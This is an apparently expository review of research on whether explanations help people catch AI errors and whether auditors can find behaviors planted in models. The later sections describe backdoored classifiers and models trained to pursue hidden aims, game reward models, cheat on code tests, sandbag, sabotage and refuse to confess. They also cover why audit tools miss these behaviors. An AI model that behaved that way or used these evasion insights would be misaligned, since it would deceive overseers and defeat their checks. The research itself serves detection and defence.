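A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag helps only if the person looking at it recognizes the problem. Whether people recognize such faults depends partly on what they have to decide. An engineer inspecting a model before release must decide whether to reject the whole model. She can look at many inputs to work out a general rule, such as "the model relies on the tag". A doctor with one patient must decide whether to override a single output of a model that is usually right. He needs to know whether this patient has pneumonia, and even a model with a serious fault may be right about that.

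### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often judge how well people do the doctor's task by whether they rely on the model appropriately, which usually means accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply the definition until the outcome is known. Suppose two loan applications are identical and a model predicts that both borrowers will repay. If only one does, the definition implies that the loan officer should have accepted the prediction for that borrower and rejected it for the other, although the officer could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if people follow the model whenever they can expect it to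 do better than they would.

Their definition is fairer to the loan officer. But a safeguard is meant to catch errors, so a test of a safeguard has to count the errors it catches. An invented example shows why average accuracy is not enough. A model answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. People make the final decisions, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
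|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, while the number of errors caught falls from 10 to 6. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would reach 80% accuracy but catch no errors.

People shown these explanations make eight fewer unnecessary rejections but miss four more errors, so the explanations do more harm than good if a missed error is more than twice as harmful as an unnecessary rejection. In medicine, sending a sick patient home can easily be that harmful.

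The example also shows how to recognize persuasion. With explanations, people accept 90% of right outputs, up from 80%, and 70% of wrong outputs, up from 50%, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 30 points to 20. The gap would have widened if the explanations had helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Many researchers set a higher standard, complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld point out that in many studies that reported a benefit from explanations, the model was much more accurate than the people, so explanations that merely persuaded people to agree with it would also have raised their scores.

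Catching a model's error also corrects it in a yes-or-no task, but may not when there are more possible answers. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell whether it is right. If one person is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, their final scores are 82% and 55%, although both catch every error.

### Rejecting a faulty model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller study, run with 54 people two years before the 200-person study of dog-breed models. Participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, on the same scale from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. The table gives some of the median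 ratings.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on a shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose last layer had random weights and one that was classifying breeds it had never learned. But they rarely cited the heatmaps as their reason. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions, which anyone who knows dog breeds can spot without a heatmap.

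A shortcut is harder to notice this way, because the model can name the breeds correctly as long as the pictures contain the shortcut. Most participants said the heatmaps for this model didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps, though their results are somewhat better for two of the methods. The median rating fell from 4 for the normal model to 2 for the one with the shortcut when people saw gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, but it did not fall with integrated gradients. No group saw the predictions without heatmaps, so it is unknown how much of the fall the heatmaps caused. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also warns that people may have relied on the labels only because they could judge them. Someone who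 cannot read X-rays could not judge a model's labels for them.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understood a model by asking them to predict its answers. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but one group saw none. Another saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model, to control for the possibility that any map would make people pay closer attention. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test.

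One of the three tasks repeated the husky and wolf problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, and a standard network had misclassified half of the pictures. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing would score 50%.

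| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map computed without the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| GradCAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the huskies and wolves. Each person took part in only one condition, so this result provides the comparison that the original husky study lacked. Some methods also helped with the leaves, but none of the six that Colin and colleagues tried helped with the foxes, the only task about understanding the mistakes of an ordinary, good model.

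Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not what about that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights snow, the reader can see what the model relied on. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still does not know whether the model used their width, color or shape. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

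Colin and colleagues found that more faithful heatmaps were not more useful. Some of the methods that scored best on an erasure test, which measures faithfulness, helped people least. An engineer who chooses a method by its faithfulness score therefore cannot assume that she will understand the result.

### Overriding a single wrong output

When a model is simple enough to read, there is no doubt that the explanation is faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how such a model works helps people correct its large mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some also saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features.

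The formula added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom. That worked well for ordinary apartments but made the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, which a careful reader of the formula could have noticed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, although they would have done better by accepting its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

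In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved the estimates, and among those warned, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

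These results concern one simple model and people with no special training, so they may not apply to doctors. But they show that a true and complete explanation can make an error harder to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, used the same formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice, and designed their test cases accordingly. An engineer searching for a model's weak points could do the same, with time to think and without having to estimate a price.

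*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and others at the University of Michigan, reports a trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without a model was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

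For most of the nine cases, the clinicians also saw a model's assessment. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the assessments and 231 to see the assessments alone. The heatmaps for the biased models showed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

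The table shows the change in accuracy from the clinicians' unaided level, in percentage points. The figure for the biased models with heatmaps is calculated from the 2.3-point improvement that Healthcare Dive reported for heatmaps.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

When the model was biased, heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians had lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. Though the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller, clinicians who saw the evidence of the fault still did much worse than they would have alone. The trial gives no sign that the heatmaps made over-reliance worse, as the apartment formula had, but they did not prevent it.

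Clinicians may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that almost 67% of them were unaware that models could be systematically biased. The researchers thought that more training might help, and that text might describe a model's behavior better than images. The study used written cases, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

Heatmaps add little even when nobody has sabotaged the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Overall accuracy also does not show how many of the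 model's errors the neurosurgeons caught.

### Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent text, which, unlike a heatmap, people can read without first learning how to interpret it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these explanations often convince people without helping them judge the answer better.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had no means of checking the model's answers themselves. Different groups saw different kinds of text:

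- the reasoning trace, which is what the model writes while working toward an answer
- a summary of that trace
- an explanation written after the answer
- arguments both for and against the answer

Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in the invented example. Only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

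Readers also overlook mistakes in the reasoning itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. How much they trusted the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. People who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer errors. These are correlations, so the influence could run the other way, since someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree. Readers were particularly poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled them in themselves, as people do in everyday arguments.

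People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them catch errors. In a fact-checking study from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Participants rated both kinds about equally useful, but they gave higher ratings when the model was right or very certain, whereas a safeguard would need to be most useful when the model is wrong.

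The results are better when the text cites outside sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation were another cue that an answer might be unreliable. The benefit of sources presumably depends on their quality, so broken links or worthless pages probably would not help.

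### Why people accept wrong answers

One proposed reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, so they may not examine the explanation closely. Fok and Weld cite evidence that explanations can increase trust regardless of their quality.

Readers' prior beliefs also affect whether they catch errors. Highlighted features that fit what readers already think confirm their view, and when the features don't fit, readers may find it easier to explain the difference away than to reconsider the answer. For example, a clinician who already suspects pneumonia might dismiss highlighting on the bones as noise. This would explain why, in *Critical or Compliant?*, agreement with the conclusion mattered more than the quality of the reasoning.

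People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They showed them three kinds of explanation:

- how much each feature contributed to one applicant's score
- what the applicant would have to change to get a different result
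- a curve of how the score would change if one feature varied

The participants usually understood what each explanation stated, but when the researchers asked for information it did not contain, they often invented an answer without noticing. For example, some used the curve to judge how important a feature was. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they omit details that people need to interpret them correctly, and people fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

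Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first says what the current explanation cannot establish and why, then offers a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions. The study tested how well participants understood explanations, not whether they caught more of the model's errors.

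Xuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that people treat an explanation of one prediction as a description of the model in general. This habit is especially dangerous for an engineer who is about to approve a model. A reader who sees a heatmap highlighting the joint in one X-ray may easily conclude that the model also uses the joint in others, which the heatmap does not show.

In another account of over-reliance, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many will do neither and accept the answer. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

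### Answers that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw an explanation in the form of a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

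The small mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the large ones 50 by 50. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small or medium mazes. In the large mazes, which take the most work to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance and made people's final answers more accurate.

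The researchers then varied how much effort it took to read the explanation. They gave some participants the same path in words, as a long list such as "left, left, up, right". The list was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong suggestion.

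People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. People check more when checking is easy or when correct answers earn more, so over-reliance does not seem to be the fixed weakness of human thinking that some researchers had suggested.

Fok and Weld make a broader claim from published studies. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They classify 29 tasks from earlier experiments:

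| Did the explanation enable verification? | Tasks | Person and model together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | in all 5 |
| No | 24 | in 3, but also without explanations |

The five successes include the mazes, trivia questions and questions that people could answer from Wikipedia. The failures include predictions of income, loan defaults and reoffending. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification. People can also check the answers in all five successful tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of the success is due to the explanations rather than the tasks. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed only how much effort checking took.

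Two examples from Fok and Weld show that the format of an explanation does not determine whether it helps people catch errors. Suppose a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia. The highlighted words are enough to confirm the answer. But suppose a model calls a film review positive and highlights its praise of the special effects, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find the mistake, the reader would have to read the whole review, which is the original task.

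The finding that sources reduce over-reliance on language models fits this account, because readers can open the sources and check them. The poor record of reasoning traces also fits, since following a long argument may take as much effort as answering the question. The benefit of showing arguments for and against an answer fits less well, because people in that experiment became better at judging answers they could not verify. Seeing the strongest objection to an answer may help people judge it even when they cannot verify it.

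Some designers try to make people think harder instead of making checks easier, for instance by having them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise concludes from several studies that such measures reduce over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. It proposes scoring explanations directly by how well they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

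For many important decisions, an explanation gives people little they can verify. No explanation can confirm today whether a borrower will repay in five years. A heatmap of an X-ray shows where a model found its evidence, but a doctor still has to read the X-ray to tell whether the patient has pneumonia. Even in a maze, a path that crosses a wall proves only that the suggested route is wrong, and another route may lead to the same exit. The simulated AI's errors were also unusually easy to catch because every one was visible in the explanation, whereas real models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible.

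The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues against using post hoc explanations to build users' trust. It distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on consistent performance and outputs that people can check. It proposes that qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would relieve individual doctors of checking predictions, which they do badly, but they would still not know which of today's predictions are wrong.

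Explanations that make individual answers easier to verify do little to help someone judge the whole model. Fok and Weld say that their argument concerns only individual decisions, and that an explanation of one need not be faithful to how the model reached it. For example, a path highlighted through a maze lets anyone confirm the model's choice of exit, whether or not the model found it that way. But an engineer deciding whether to approve the model learns only that it solved that maze correctly.

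## Finding planted behaviors by looking inside a model

Auditing a secretly altered model tests the first three premises of the safeguard argument together: that the explanation is true of the model, that the alteration shows in the explanation, and that the auditor recognizes the alteration.

An auditor who does not know the trigger can test a model for a very long time and see nothing wrong. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible phrases is

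10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 1,000,000,000,000

Trying them all at a million phrases a day would take about 2,700 years. A trigger can also be a situation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five small language models a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks or doing only part of a task. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers also trained five control models without the habits, then tried ten known ways of bringing out hidden behavior, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The altered models showed the habits about as often as the control models did, so these tests could not distinguish the two groups.

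Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a planted behavior because the weights are altered whether or not the trigger is present. The model also has to process every input in a way that would detect the trigger, which may leave traces in its activations on ordinary inputs. One feature visualization method detected all six of Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks from photographs without triggers.

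However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model. Not every attacker can use such a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only through the labels of doctored training examples, as most published attacks on language models do. Kaneko proves that a defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the attacker's training. But an auditor who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, and the proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

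### Triggers in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. To do this, they altered or relabeled a small part of its training images, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger and one in 1,500 for each natural-object trigger.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
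|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | a smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Picture redrawn in another style | elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the picture | a fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The altered network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the original on ordinary images. A buyer without the original for comparison would probably not have noticed the difference.

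The researchers first tested 16 feature attribution methods under ideal conditions, using images that already contained one of the patches. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location and compared the results with an edge detector's. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image after another and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest struggled to match it. Hiding whole regions at once probably helped occlusion, as it helped SHAP in Sun and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

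Unlike attribution, feature synthesis does not need an image that contains the trigger. It starts from one of the network's possible labels, such as "bullfrog", and gradually changes an artificial patch until the network assigns that label to any image the patch is pasted into. If a smiley triggers the "bullfrog" label, the patch may come to look like a smiley. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones by showing the resulting pictures to 1,000 people and asking them to pick the real trigger from eight options.

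Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best methods did clearly better, but no single method got them above 50%, and none helped with the redrawn styles. TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct triggers, was among the worst. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

A real auditor would have a harder task. The participants knew that a trigger existed and saw it in a list of eight options. The researchers had also told the software which class the trigger produced, whereas an auditor would have to search all 1,000. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and an engineer could test each guess by pasting the suspected trigger into new pictures.

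One of the new methods also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of real photographs for pieces that resemble the artificial patches. In an ordinary network, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope could make the network answer "carton", and adding young children to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle".

### A hidden aim in a language model

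Hidden behavior in a language model can be much harder to describe than a smiley. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports a game in which four teams of researchers examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The altered model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden aim was to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, imitating human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the chatbot on made-up documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit the reasons for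 its behavior.

The four teams had different levels of access to the model, and only three could search a sample of its training data. After a period of free investigation, all four received one of the 52 behaviors. They had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model about them. They had picked up clues in several ways. For example, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when auditors wrote the beginning of a secret note for it, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

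The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. In a 90-minute search, one of its researchers gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded most strongly to the documents about reward models.

Anthropic later found the documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. The search worked because the sentence and the documents were both about unintended behavior in AI systems. Although the researcher had at first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, finding the documents required no knowledge of the model's internals.

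The autoencoder did have an advantage when the researchers started from a symptom. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar recipes will turn up nothing suspicious, but some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about errors in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

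The game therefore shows that examining a model's internals can sometimes explain an odd behavior when an easier search fails. It gives little evidence of how often this happens, because only four teams took part and they differed in more than their tools. Real faults also seldom come with documents that explain them. Anthropic concludes that the work does not yet show whether interpretability helps in real audits.

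Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI auditor, a language model that could chat with the altered model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs. It often stuck with an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

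If the runs were independent, just four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Pooling many runs did no better than that, probably because the runs made similar mistakes or the pooling step missed some correct answers. Winning required both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so the auditor might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

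### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A game with one altered model cannot show which tools work in general. AuditBench, the collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 14 hidden behaviors. Some, unlike flattery, appear only in a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

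For each behavior, the researchers trained four models in different ways. They planted the behavior in half of the models with example conversations, and in the other half with 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behavior had appeared. They then trained all the models not to confess. Some learned only from examples of evasive answers, while the rest also learned from confessions marked as bad answers. This stricter training reduced the confession rate to about 2% or less.

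The AI auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers compared 13 tool sets. One only let the auditor chat with the model under investigation, and the other 12 each added something to chat. At the end of each audit, the auditor made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of the 56 models and 13 tool sets, or 11,648 in total.

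Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the auditor succeeded in about 37% of audits with chat alone and in more than 50% with the best black-box tools. They later found an error in the training data of some models, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. The table shows some of the corrected results.

| Added to chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | black-box | 35.5% |
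| Many raw texts for the model to continue | black-box | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | black-box | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words already written | black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that tests models in preset scenarios | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tool sets, another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat, succeeding 34.5% to 35.0% of the time.

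The white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, such as the difference between its activations for honest and dishonest answers. The logit lens translates activations from partway through the network into the words the model seems about to write. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

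| Behavior learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | evasive examples only | success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | evasive examples only | about 34% with and without them |
| Documents | stricter | 3.5 points lower than chat alone |
| Conversations | stricter | 3.8 points lower than chat alone |

So the tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Black-box tools also had trouble with the hardest models. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, nine of the 12 additions did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

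An average can hide large effects on single behaviors. One planted behavior is expressing doubts about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the March results, activation oracles raised detection of this behavior from 0% to 88% in one of the easier models. In the repeated experiment, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But the auditor also found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so an auditor with those tools would have gained little from looking inside the model.

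The model that praises Anthropic's staff is a better example of a trigger, because it behaves normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this behavior by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic's staff, so it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This suggests that an auditor may not have to guess a trigger if it can get the model to write it.

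### Why good evidence often fails to help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditor, by checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The AI auditor underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. The tools that wrote many varied inputs automatically did not rely on the auditor to think of them, which helps explain why those tools performed best.

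Misleading output also distracts auditors from better ideas. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time following these up. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Auditors that read them questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these auditors used their questions to check suspicions from the reports, such as a desire for self-preservation. On the easiest group of models, steering toward honesty lowered the success rate by 11 points and Petri's reports lowered it by 5.

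The third reason is that the auditor can have good evidence and still misinterpret it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. In another case, Petri's reports plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

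A person can sometimes catch sabotage that an automated auditor's summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two normal ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with test scenarios. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost among thousands of conversations with minor oddities. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was a black-box audit, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing; one wrote about its "hidden goal" while reasoning about a task.

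The normal models in that experiment matter because a useful audit also has to clear models that have nothing wrong with them. AuditBench does not measure this, because every one of its models has a hidden behavior and a wrong guess carries no penalty if one of the auditor's other nine is right. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave a team of auditors five models. Two concealed their abilities on tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes for deception identified an underperforming model but also raised false alarms. When the auditors could train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

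Some of the gap may come from early versions of the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way to steer models toward honesty, which it tested on the AuditBench models that had learned from documents. The auditor succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with the new steering tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original tool. This matches the best black-box tool, which reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of these models. The result does not cover the models that had learned from conversations, where the original white-box tools had not helped. More capable AI auditors may also make better use of the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

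### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who examines a single model has to find one odd behavior among everything it has learned. If the auditor also has the version from before the behavior was planted, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and looked at the first few words of each:

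difference = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

The researchers averaged this difference over all the texts and translated it into words. They also added it to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and its average difference translated into "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cozy coffee for a cat lover.

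Researchers tested 33 altered models. An AI auditor given evidence from inside the models was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the original and fine-tuned versions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This is one of the largest gains from white-box evidence in these experiments. However, it may be due to how researchers make such models, because most of the trace left by fine-tuning disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as developers of real models usually do.

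*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their activations. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Suppose that after "The weather tomorrow will be", the original model gives "cake" a score of 1.0 and the fine-tuned one gives it 2.5. Both still answer "sunny", so a reader wouldn't notice the increase. The method finds the words whose scores rise most at each position in a large collection of ordinary text, then counts how often each word is among them. If "cake" is near the top of that count, the fine-tuning was probably related to baking.

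This method found more relevant words than comparing activations did and helped an AI auditor give better answers, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the hidden topic. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of them. The lists can also contain byproducts of training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking and computer code, one group of words consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

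*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two further comparisons on AuditBench. The first keeps only the strongest single pattern in the weight change between the two versions, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates a new behavior there. It did much better than earlier methods on models fine-tuned on documents, but barely improved on the baseline for those fine-tuned on conversations. The second compares output scores and did equally well. It can also use a model instructed to behave safely as the reference, instead of the earlier version.

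That option matters because a buyer often receives only the finished model, while a developer has every earlier version and can compare them whenever the model changes. The simplest of these comparisons needs only output scores, so the benefit comes more from having an earlier version to compare with than from access to the model's internals.

### Whether planted behaviors are a fair test

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, and faults that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find.

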